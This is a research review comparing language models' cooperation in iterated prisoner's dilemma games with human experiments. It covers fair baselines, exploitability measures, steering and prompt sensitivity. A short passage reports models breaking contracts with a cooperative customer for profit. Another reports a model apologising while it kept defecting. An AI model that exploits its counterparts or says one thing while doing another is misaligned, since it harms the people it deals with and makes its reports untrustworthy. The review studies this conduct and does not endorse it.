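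The strategies changed as much as the rates. In a survey of 15 papers, Dal Bó and Fréchette later estimated that about two-thirds of the students played ALLD at δ = 0.75 when R was 32, and that none did when R was 48. ALLD, grim trigger and tit for tat together account for most human play in the survey, and few people play ALLC.

The survey also makes it possible to estimate what people would do with the usual payoffs. It reduces the payoffs to two numbers, the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector, each relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation:

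gain = (T − R) ÷ (R − P)  and  loss = (P − S) ÷ (R − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Putting these into the survey's fitted equations for opening moves gives:

| δ | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single round) | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 63% | 75% |

Results from individual experiments vary widely around such estimates, but they clearly show that people new to the game play a single round much as they play a long match, while experienced players play the two very differently. This helps explain why the first experiments with matches that ended at random found that repetition had little effect, since each person played only one match per condition.

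Participants seem to learn partly from chance events in earlier matches. In the survey, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had opened with it, although they now usually had a different partner. They were also about 6 points more likely to open with cooperation after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five, even though match length was random.

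Participants' characteristics seem to matter less. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that gender, economics training, patience or attitude to risk systematically affects cooperation when it can be an equilibrium. When choosing a human baseline, it is therefore probably more important to match the game than the participants.

### Games with a known end

Affonso, and Akata and colleagues, told their models how many rounds they would play, so their results should be compared with data from people who also knew this, not with data from games with a random end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) re-analysed the choices of 340 people in five earlier experiments with a known end and reported a new one. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether people learn backward induction. Some found that defection began earlier as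 players gained experience, and others that it began later.

Embrey and colleagues explain the disagreement by two kinds of learning that have opposite effects on cooperation. Inexperienced players often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defect for good. This raises the cooperation rate by removing stray early defections. But players also choose an earlier round from match to match, which lowers the rate. On balance, average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

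People also cooperate more at the start of longer games. A longer game makes a cooperative partner more valuable, because there are more rounds in which to earn R instead of P. It also requires more steps of backward reasoning, which may be too many for people to follow. Embrey and colleagues compared two games of different lengths in which cooperation was equally valuable, and found similar opening cooperation in both. This suggests that the value of cooperation matters more than the number of steps.

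In most of the experiments, human cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. The models that kept cooperating to the end of the matches run by Affonso and by Pal and colleagues clearly differ from people in this respect. GPT-5, which defected only in the last round of Pal and colleagues' matches, played more like an experienced person who starts defecting only late in a match.

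### One round and a hundred rounds

An average cooperation rate of about 37% is sometimes quoted for people who play a single round. It probably comes from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), which pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. The paper's main finding is that the risk of being the only one to cooperate best explains differences in the rates in single-round games, while the temptation to defect best explains them in games with a known end. The average therefore reflects the payoffs that experimenters chose. With the usual payoffs, 37% lies between the estimates for a first attempt (43%) and a seventh (20%).

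At the other extreme, *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner’s dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people in Brussels played 100 rounds without being told how many there would be. The screen showed only the previous round. The human rates quoted earlier, 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with a partner that changed every round, come from this experiment. The first rate is almost twice the second, although the payoffs and number of rounds were the same.

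The 56.1% is also an average over very different pairs. Some participants ended up cooperating fully, and others played much like ALLD or tit for tat. By the limits given earlier, the mutual cooperation rate (CC) could be anywhere from 12% to 56%, and the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 don't narrow this range. But Montero-Porras and colleagues report that mutual cooperation and mutual defection were the most common outcomes with fixed partners, which puts CC in the upper half of the range.

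Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. If so, how people play in a ten-round match is a poor guide to how they would play later, and a model that resembles them over ten rounds may not do so over a hundred.

### "Nicer than humans"

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) compared people with three models that are now old: Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100 matches of 100 rounds in each condition, against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 to make the opponent more or less hostile. The prompt included the usual payoffs, the number of rounds, the move names "Cooperate" and "Defect", and an instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run.

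The researchers took more care than most to check that the models could follow the game. They quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and scores, and added running totals to the prompt when Llama 2 proved bad at adding up. They also found that Llama 2 played differently depending on how much of the game's history was in its prompt. Against ALLD, which always defects, Llama 2 with the full history switched to defection within about ten rounds, but later drifted back and cooperated fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds in its prompt, it kept defecting. The researchers used the shorter history from then on.

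Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated in up to 40% of rounds, but became suddenly more cooperative when opponents cooperated in about two-thirds of rounds. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually, cooperating in 20% to 40% of rounds against hostile opponents and never quite reaching 100%, even against an opponent that always cooperated (ALLC). Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent except ALLC. Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and that Llama 3 was closer to human players.

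The experiment had no human participants, so the comparison relies on published work, including Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, where many students played ALLD under unfavourable conditions. Those conditions were a low reward or a short expected future, and the students played against other students who could respond to them. The models instead played a long match with fixed payoffs, against opponents that varied in hostility. People might also have opened with cooperation against a random opponent in a hundred-round match.

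Random opponents are also an odd test of niceness, because they never reward cooperation or punish defection. Always defecting is the best reply to all of them. Against an opponent that cooperates 80% of the time, it earns 4.2 points a round, while always cooperating earns 2.4. A model that cooperates with such an opponent may be generous, or it may have failed to notice that its moves don't affect the opponent's.

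The claimed difference from people is also tiny in the most hostile conditions, where Fontana and colleagues matched the models' play to grim trigger and human play to ALLD. Against an opponent that cooperates 40% of the time, grim trigger cooperates in an average of 1.7 rounds out of 100, and ALLD in none.

The experiment showed that three models can react very differently to the same opponents and prompt, and that two of them kept cooperating despite a fair number of defections. But to establish that they were nicer than people, the researchers would have needed people to play the same opponents. Such experiments are feasible. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* re-analyses one in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program that was either generous or extortionate. The payoffs, in euros, were one-tenth of the usual ones, and the students knew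 only that they would play many rounds. De Melo and colleagues' models faced the same two kinds of partner, so these students would be a much closer baseline than people who played each other.

### The right average from the wrong players

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, reproduced a human experiment. More than 600 people had played in a network, each choosing one move per round that applied to all their neighbours. Each player had four neighbours in one version, a lattice, and 2 to 16 in the other. The researchers put a language model in each person's place and called the moves "GREEN" and "BROWN". A player earned 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, and 0 against a defector whichever move they chose.

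The experimenters first tried nine open models on the lattice. The models' levels of cooperation varied widely, and the experimenters chose a Llama 4 model because its average was closest to the human one, so some of the later agreement results from this selection. In the control condition, they rewired the network every round so that players kept changing neighbours.

| Network | People's cooperation rate | Spread between people | Models' cooperation rate | Spread between models |
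|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points. The models' average rate was within 10 points of the human average in every condition, and both fell early and then levelled off. But on the lattice, individual rates varied much less among the models than among the people, which is unsurprising for copies of one model. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the people with hypothetical players who each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average. In two of the four conditions, these random players matched the human distribution of individual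 rates better than the models did.

The models also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People cooperated more when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, and this roughly linear relation depended on their own last move. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, models that had just cooperated were typically about 40 percentage points off the human rate of cooperating again. Models that had just defected cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated, the opposite of the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the models with random players reduced the 40-point error only to about 26 points, so excessive consistency doesn't fully explain it.

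A simulation like this might give a rough forecast of average cooperation in a similar network. It would be a poor way to test whether, for example, people would cooperate more if they could see more of their neighbours' moves, because that depends on how individuals respond.

### When the partner changes

People cooperated about 8 percentage points less in both networks when their neighbours kept changing. The models cooperated about 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more in the uneven network.

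*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested five small open models and reported a similar result with pairs. In Montero-Porras and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated half as often when their partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round whether or not partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners.

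Phi cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners, almost the reverse of the human rates. Pooling the two conditions would hide this difference, because Phi's average cooperation rate was 39% and the human average was 42%.

The test has its own weaknesses. Each model played only one run of 100 rounds per condition. The "changing" partner was a single agent without memory, and only the prompt told the model that its opponent would change. With a fixed partner, the model saw the whole history, whereas people saw only the last round. The prompt also told the model that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", an instruction that human players don't need.

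Human cooperation doesn't always fall to single-round levels when players change partners. Duffy and Ochs (2009), whose work Dal Bó and Fréchette review, found that it fell to about that level in groups of six and 14. Camera and Casari (2009) found that groups of four sustained cooperation, even though players couldn't identify their partners. Players in such a small group are likely to meet the same people again soon, so a comparison between agents and people should match group size as well as the pairing rule.

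### What a fair comparison has to match

To compare a model's rate with a human one, researchers need the same payoffs, horizon, partner matching, experience and instructions. Payoffs are the easiest to match. The survey found that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant, or adding a constant to them, did not significantly change people's behavior, so researchers can use the gain and loss defined above to find a human experiment with comparable payoffs. To match the horizon, the prompt has to tell the model what people were told, whether that was a continuation probability, a number of rounds or nothing.

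Instructions include the wording, the goal, the names of the moves and how much of the history a player can see. People in these experiments also usually earned money for their points, which has no obvious counterpart for a model.

Experience is the hardest condition to match between models and human players. A model starts each match with no record of earlier ones, like a person playing for the first time, but its training text probably includes far more about the prisoner's dilemma than most students have read. Researchers could put earlier matches in the prompt, or compare the model with both new and experienced players.

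*CoopEval* shows how much this choice matters. With its payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the survey's equations give these estimates of how often people open with cooperation, next to the models' rates over all rounds:

| | People, first match | People, fifteenth match | Models in *CoopEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 40% | 7% | 9.7% |
| Repeated, δ = 0.8 | 54% | 61% | 77% |

In single rounds, the models in *CoopEval* cooperated far less than new players but about as often as experienced ones. In repeated games, they cooperated more than either group, and the gap may be larger than these rates show, because people usually cooperate less over all rounds than in the opening round. Cooperation rates in single and repeated play differed by about 14 percentage points for new players, 54 for experienced players and 67 for the models. On this measure, the models resemble experienced players.

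## Telling a reciprocal player from an exploitable one

In repeated games, the models in *CoopEval* cooperated more often than even experienced people do. This counts in their favour if the cooperation rate measures good character or joint payoffs. But a company that wants an agent to negotiate for it needs to know whether a player that cooperates 77% of the time is returning its partner's cooperation or letting the partner take advantage of it, and the rate alone doesn't show this.

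### Who comes out ahead

Both players earn the same in a round of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so only unilateral defection can put one of them ahead. Player 1 earns T − S more than player 2 in each DC round and T − S less in each CD round. With CD and DC as shares of rounds, the gap per round is:

player 1's payoff − player 2's payoff = (T − S) × (DC − CD)

Since the cooperation rates are p₁ = CC + CD and p₂ = CC + DC, the difference DC − CD equals p₂ − p₁, and:

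player 1's payoff − player 2's payoff = (T − S) × (p₂ − p₁)

The player with the lower cooperation rate scores higher than its opponent. With the usual payoffs, a difference of 10 percentage points gives that player an average lead of half a point per round, whether the rates are 100% and 90% or 10% and 0%.

Tit for tat against ALLD is an example of the second case. Over ten rounds, tit for tat cooperates once for 0 points, then defects nine times for 1 point each, averaging 0.9 points a round. ALLD earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, averaging 1.4. The cooperation rates are 10% and 0%, so the gap in average score is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points.

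Tit for tat never finishes ahead of its partner and never more than 5 points behind, however long the match. It cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move, so it cooperates either as often as its partner or once more. Grim trigger can't fall more than 5 points behind either, because a partner can exploit it only once. ALLC falls another 5 points behind each time its partner defects, and in a population with persistent defectors this happens against each of them.

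Self-play can't reveal this weakness. Two copies of a model cooperate equally often on average, so neither gets ahead on average.

A player can also outscore its partner and still score poorly. ALLD beats tit for tat, but its 1.4 points are less than half the 3 that tit for tat earns with a copy of itself. Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in any match, yet it won the tournament of computer strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in 1980.

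### Testing with fixed opponents

Results against ALLD and ALLC are easy to interpret because each opponent rules out half of the outcomes. Mutual cooperation is impossible against ALLD, so a model's cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which ALLD exploits it. Each time the model cooperates, it scores 1 point less than if it had defected, and ALLD scores 4 more. A rate of 10% in a ten-round match may only reflect cooperation in the first round, so it is best to leave that round out when measuring exploitability.

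A high mutual defection (DD) rate against ALLD is a good sign, because a model with a 90% rate has protected itself in nine rounds out of ten. In self-play, the same rate would be a poor result, since the two copies would average at most 1.2 points a round instead of the 3 available from mutual cooperation.

Against ALLC, mutual defection is impossible, so the model's defection rate is the share of rounds in which it exploits its opponent. This is not necessarily a fault. Each defection gains 2 points and never provokes retaliation, so a player that only wants points should defect in every round once it has identified its opponent as ALLC. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection can be the best choice against a player known to always cooperate. However, ALLC behaves the same as tit for tat and grim trigger until the model defects, so an early defection may be an experiment or a precaution.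 Only repeated defection against a partner that never responds is good evidence of willingness to exploit.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents, and its prompt gave the chance of another round as 70%. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and measured which type of opponent it would name and which move it would choose at that point.

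Against ALLC, which always cooperates, the model's probability of defecting at the end of its reasoning rose from 60% in the first ten rounds to 92% in the next ten and 98% in the last ten. Its probability of correctly identifying ALLC rose from 65% to 100%. The researchers treat this as the model learning the optimal move.

The same model did badly against tit for tat, where its probability of defection rose from 55% to 73%. With a 70% chance of another round, unbroken cooperation with tit for tat earns 10 points on average and constant defection only 7.3. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misidentified tit for tat as ALLD. Reasoning lowered its probability of cooperating with tit for tat from 71% before it wrote anything to 35% by the end.

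A high defection rate can therefore reflect a correct inference against ALLC but a mistake against tit for tat. A test needs at least one opponent that responds to the model's moves, because only play against such an opponent can show whether the model can sustain cooperation that benefits it. Affonso's set of 13 fixed opponents includes several responsive ones, among them one version of tit for tat that forgives 10% of defections and another that opens with defection.

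Newer models seem better at protecting themselves than at refraining from exploiting others. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models agree on contracts as customers or suppliers and then decide whether to comply. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made higher profits than a cooperative reference agent by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. Models defected in return in 89.5% to 100% of the games where the other side defected. These contract games are not a two-move prisoner's dilemma, but the models clearly did not cooperate unconditionally, as an ALLC player would.

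### Steering a model towards agreeableness

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, turned the tests with fixed opponents into four rates:

- Troublemaking: how often the model defects after ALLC has cooperated.
- Exploitability: how often it cooperates with ALLD.
- Forgiveness: how often it cooperates after a random opponent has defected and then cooperated.
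- Retaliation: how often it defects in response to a random opponent's defection.

Together these separate all four of the main reference strategies:

| Strategy | Troublemaking | Exploitability after round 1 | Forgiveness | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tit for tat | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ALLD | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

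In a preliminary comparison of three small open models, the median cooperation rate ranged from 10% for Gemma 2 9B to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. The main experiments used Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in ten-round matches. Each player got 1 year in prison if both cooperated and 3 years if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got 5 years and the other went free.

Ong and colleagues changed the model's personality by editing its internal activations. For agreeableness, they gave it pairs of prompts that described its personality as 100% or 0% agreeable and found the main direction in which its activations differed. They then multiplied this direction by 3.5 and added it to the activations in the model's middle layers while it played. They did the same for the other four Big Five personality traits.

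Without steering, the median was 0% for exploitability, 0% for forgiveness and 100% for retaliation, which fits both grim trigger and ALLD. The troublemaking rate distinguishes the two. Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness reduced the median troublemaking rate to zero, so the unsteered model must have defected against ALLC in a typical match. In one printed example, the unsteered model defected after mutual cooperation, reasoning that the other prisoner might always defect. Its low exploitability came at least partly from distrust, which protects a player but also prevents cooperation.

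Steering towards agreeableness raised median exploitability to 44% and forgiveness to 75%, and lowered retaliation to 25%. The 44% probably means that the model cooperated in four of the nine rounds after the first. Cooperating four times would add 8 years to the 27 that the model would have served by defecting in all nine.

Agreeableness was far more useful when both players had it. In matches where the players could also exchange messages, two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered ones. A pair could serve between 20 and 60 years over ten rounds, so the unsteered pair must have served at least 50, which means nearly constant defection, and the agreeable pair at most 24, which means nearly constant cooperation. But steering players towards agreeableness or conscientiousness also made them easier to exploit, and they did worst when the researchers compared each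 player's sentence with its opponent's.

The study tested one small model, and the researchers chose the steering strength to maximise the effect. The result shows that the trade-off can occur, but gives little idea of how large it would be in a model that its developer trained to be agreeable.

### Generous and extortionate partners

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, used four opponents that are less extreme and less predictable than ALLC and ALLD, taken from an earlier experiment with people. Two are generous and two extortionate, like the partners in De Melo and colleagues' experiment. The generous opponents open with cooperation. The extortionate ones open with defection, return cooperation only some of the time and never cooperate after a defection.

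Jung and colleagues had five small open models each play 50 matches of 30 rounds against every opponent. The prompt gave the usual payoffs and the number of rounds, and told the model to maximise the total score. They then calculated two differences in each model's cooperation rate. The first is its rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second is its rate after both players cooperated (CC) minus its rate after it cooperated and its partner defected (CD), which measures how sharply the model reacts to defection.

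The table gives both in percentage points, with calculated values for the reference strategies:

| Player | Generous minus extortionate | After CC minus after CD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 | +93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 | +47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7 | +14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −28 |
| Grim trigger | +97 | +100 |
| Tit for tat | +89 | +100 |
| ALLC | 0 | 0 |
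| ALLD | 0 | undefined |

The top three are reasoning models, and only two of them reacted strongly to their partners. Llama cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones, and more after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance".

Qwen punished defection almost as reliably as tit for tat but adjusted less to the type of partner. It could evidently reciprocate, but its written reasoning suggests that it adjusted less because it often treated each round as if it were the last. In one round, it estimated a 50% chance that the partner would cooperate, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5, and defected without considering the effect on later rounds. When Jung and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total,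 the difference in its behavior between partners rose from 53 to 80 points, while its reaction to being exploited barely changed, at 91.

Both measures are differences, so they hide how often a model cooperates. A model that always cooperates and one that cooperates at random in half of all rounds would both score zero. Olmo's near-zero figures therefore don't show whether it was usually exploited or usually uncooperative.

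A more serious problem is that cooperating with an extortionate partner can earn a player more points than defecting. Over a long match with the more extortionate of the two, a player that always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round and its partner about 3.7. If the player always defects, both earn 1. Against any of the four partners, no strategy does better in the long run than full cooperation. A player that cared only about its own points would therefore cooperate with all of them until near the end and score close to zero on both measures. A model that refuses extortion gives up points to prevent an unequal result. This could be worthwhile if its partner might respond with better terms, but these partners followed fixed rules and could not. ALLD is a cleaner test of exploitability because cooperating with it always earns less than defecting.

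De Melo and colleagues found a gap of more than 73 points between generous and extortionate partners. The newer models they tested therefore distinguish between partners much more sharply than most of the models in *SODE*, but the gap doesn't show that they earned more by doing so.

### Against 240 known strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tried to cover the range of possible opponents instead of choosing a few. They matched language models, which they do not name, with 240 strategies from Axelrod's tournaments and later work. Matches lasted either a known 50 rounds or an uncertain number with δ = 0.95, and each pairing was played 20 times.

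Singh and colleagues report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, with an average advantage of 12.6 wins per round. They also describe the models as nice, provocable and generous, meaning that they tend not to defect first and they retaliate against defection but sometimes let it pass. This description is hard to reconcile with the advantage in wins, because the payoff-gap formula implies that a player outscores its partner only by cooperating less often. A player that doesn't defect first can do this only if it keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation. Counting wins therefore rewards ungenerous play and would give tit for tat no wins.

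Two of the paper's numbers also appear to be wrong. Against fixed strategies, the models have a cooperation rate of 81.4% and a payoff of 4.25. If the payoff is a per-round average, it is impossible, because models cooperating at that rate would average only 5 − 2 × 0.814 = 3.37 points even if their partner always cooperated. The paper defines a "good partner" rating as the share of games in which a player cooperates at least as often as its partner. Tit for tat always does, so its rating should be 100%, but the results table lists 67.1%.

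Another experiment changed the opponent's strategy partway through a match. The best model needed 3.7 rounds to adjust, and ten human participants needed 5.4. This fits the abstract, which describes the models as rivalling or surpassing people, but the introduction states that they adapt more slowly. Testing against a wide range of opponents is a good idea, but these results are too inconsistent to show whether the models were reciprocal.

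### What counts as forgiveness

Several of these researchers report a rate called forgiveness, but they define it differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Singh and colleagues count a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the next round. Ong and colleagues check whether the player returns to cooperation after the opponent has.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measures how often a player returns to cooperation after mutual defection. Copies of Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds in which 10% of moves were reversed at random. For players with a neutral prompt, the rate of return rose from 9% to 22% when they could send each other messages.

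The next table applies all three definitions to the same strategies, each playing a random opponent. It includes Forgiver, the strategy that Pal and colleagues elicited from Claude Sonnet 4, which defects only after a round in which it alone cooperated:

| Strategy | Cooperates right after a defection | Cooperates once the opponent has returned to cooperation | Cooperates after mutual defection |
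|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% | 100% | never in this position |
| Forgiver | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit for tat | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ALLD | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tit for tat is either completely forgiving or completely unforgiving, depending on the definition. The forgiveness rates of 75% for agreeable Mistral-Nemo and 22% for Gemma therefore can't show which model is more forgiving. Singh and colleagues also apply their definition inconsistently, since their table gives ALLC a forgiveness of 0% although ALLC cooperates after every defection.

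Forgiveness has at least two other definitions. Fontana and colleagues weigh forgiven defections against "penalties", the times when an opponent tried to make peace by cooperating and the player kept defecting. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a theoretical study of players who take turns to move, uses the term for a strategy that punishes a defection once and then tries to restore cooperation even if the opponent has defected again. This strategy is more forgiving than tit for tat in the long run, but it scores zero for its first response to a defection.

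Judging forgiveness from what a model writes is even less reliable. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model towards forgiveness and had a GPT model rate the results. The ratings rose but did not always match the moves, and the mismatch tended to grow with stronger steering. Apologies can also mislead. In *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it but kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated.

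Measures of retaliation have a similar problem. Singh and colleagues and Ong and colleagues count any defection that follows an opponent's defection, so ALLD has a retaliation rate of 100%, the same as tit for tat, although it would have defected anyway. Fontana and colleagues count only responses to unprovoked defections, which come in the first round or follow a cooperative move. ALLD can face at most one of these per match, because it never cooperates. A defection is good evidence of retaliation only if the player was cooperating before, so Jung and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only at rounds in which the model itself had cooperated.

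### The fewest numbers that are enough

If a player is certain to be using one of the four main strategies, its cooperation rate can be enough to identify which one. Against Akata and colleagues' opponent that defects in the first round and then cooperates for nine, ALLC cooperates in 100% of rounds, tit for tat in 90%, grim trigger in 10% and ALLD in 0%. But a language model could be following some other rule, such as ignoring its opponent and defecting at random in a tenth of rounds, which also gives an average of 90%.

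Three numbers are much safer, and one opponent can still supply them all. It should cooperate for several rounds, defect once and then cooperate until the end:

| Strategy | Cooperation before the model has seen a defection | Cooperation in the round after the defection | Cooperation once the opponent has returned to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit for tat | 100% | 0% | 100% |
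| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ALLD | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out any column makes two of the strategies identical. Without the first, grim trigger looks like ALLD; without the second, tit for tat looks like ALLC; and without the third, tit for tat looks like grim trigger. Random play gives about 50% in all three. Only one round per match counts towards the second column, so estimating it reliably takes many matches.

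If the model knows when the match will end, researchers should report the last round separately. In a match that Xie and colleagues print in full, Kimi K2 Thinking spoke of cooperation throughout and cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds, then defected in the tenth. Its cooperation rate of 90% doesn't show that its only defection came in the last round.

Researchers who have a full record of play can calculate all three numbers without new experiments, if some opponents defected and then returned to cooperation. The two conditional rates that Affonso reports are not quite enough, because the rate after an opponent's cooperation combines rounds before any defection with rounds after one. A low rate may mean either that a model doesn't start cooperating or that it doesn't resume.

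## How far the rates depend on the prompt and the setup

Conditional rates can show that a model reciprocates in one experiment, but if it stopped when the prompt was reworded, the result would reflect the experiment as much as the model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the sceptics' case by varying the prompt while keeping the game the same. Four models played ten-round matches with the usual payoffs, each against a copy of itself and against ALLC, ALLD, tit for tat and random play, with 30 matches in each condition.

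### The same persona in three formats

Each prompt included a persona, a short description of the character the model should play. The persona here was a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play, and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage while staying competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote three versions of it, as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table.

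Playing a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 had a cooperation rate of 98.2% with the prose, 23.0% with the list and 97.0% with the table. The changes for all four models, in percentage points, were:

| Model | From prose to list | From prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The list and the prose differ in wording as well as format. The prose ends with "while staying competitive", which becomes a separate item in the list, "Stay strategic and competitive", and might encourage defection. This could explain Gemini's results, because the table contains the same item and Gemini cooperated equally rarely with both. It can't explain GPT-5.2's results, because its rate differed by 74 points between the list and the table, which share almost all their words.

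GPT-5.2's average payoff was 1.48 points a round lower with the list than with the prose. The formula given earlier implies that its mutual cooperation rate (CC) fell to about 20% and its mutual defection rate (DD) rose to about 73%. With the list, the two copies therefore made the same move in most rounds, usually defection.

### Game framing and memory format

Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Ye and colleagues described the same payoffs in the standard terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") and in terms of risk. The moral version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 percentage points. For each of the other models, the largest difference between versions was 3 to 9 percentage points. The risk version wrongly presents defection as the riskier move, although a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing.

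Showing past rounds in sentences instead of a table, or adding summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's rate by at most 6.2 points. The largest difference for Gemini was 13.8 points, but it was not statistically significant because Gemini's matches varied more. Thirty matches were too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

GPT-5.2's cooperation rate also differed between the framing and persona experiments, a difference the researchers did not set out to test. In the framing experiment, the moral version added 19.3 points, so GPT-5.2 can't have cooperated more than 80.7% of the time with the standard version. In the persona experiment, with the same prose persona and the same names for the moves, it cooperated 98.2% of the time, at least 17 points more. The instructions are a likely reason. The printed prompt for the framing experiment gives the goal as "to maximize your total points over all rounds",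 whereas the one for the persona experiment asks for "a reasonable action", though either would pass as an ordinary prompt for this game.

### Two copies and fixed opponents

Ye and colleagues also compared how much the persona's format mattered in the two kinds of match. Against fixed opponents, they took the size of the change in cooperation for each opponent and averaged the four. For the change from prose to list, the results in percentage points were:

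| Model | Against fixed opponents | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 |

Feedback between the players can explain the larger effects. ALLC, ALLD and random play never respond to a defection, but a copy may retaliate, and it has the altered persona too. Suppose the list makes each copy open with cooperation only 45% of the time, and the pair keeps cooperating only if both open that way. Both would do so in about 20% of matches, and nearly every round of the other matches would be mutual defection. The average cooperation rate would be about 23%, as it was for GPT-5.2.

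The effect on DeepSeek was small, probably because its copies cooperated almost all the time with either format. The drop of 1.3 points is eight extra defections in 600 decisions, and the payoffs imply that these added no rounds of mutual defection. A format that changes how a model responds to defection has no effect if nobody defects. The difference can appear against ALLD and random play, which do defect.

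Feedback doesn't explain all of the prompt's effect, however. Changing the persona from prose to a table moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 59 points against fixed opponents but only 1 point against a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate also moved more against fixed opponents, by 43 points compared with 14 against a copy.

The payoffs in the earlier paper by Ye and colleagues, from May 2026, show how extreme this was. Against ALLC, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the prose. That is the most that defecting can add, so it must have cooperated in every round with the prose and in none with the table. The same calculation gives the rate for the list:

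| Persona format | GPT-5.2 against ALLC | GPT-5.2 against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98.2% |
| List | 73% | 23.0% |
| Table | 0% | 97.0% |

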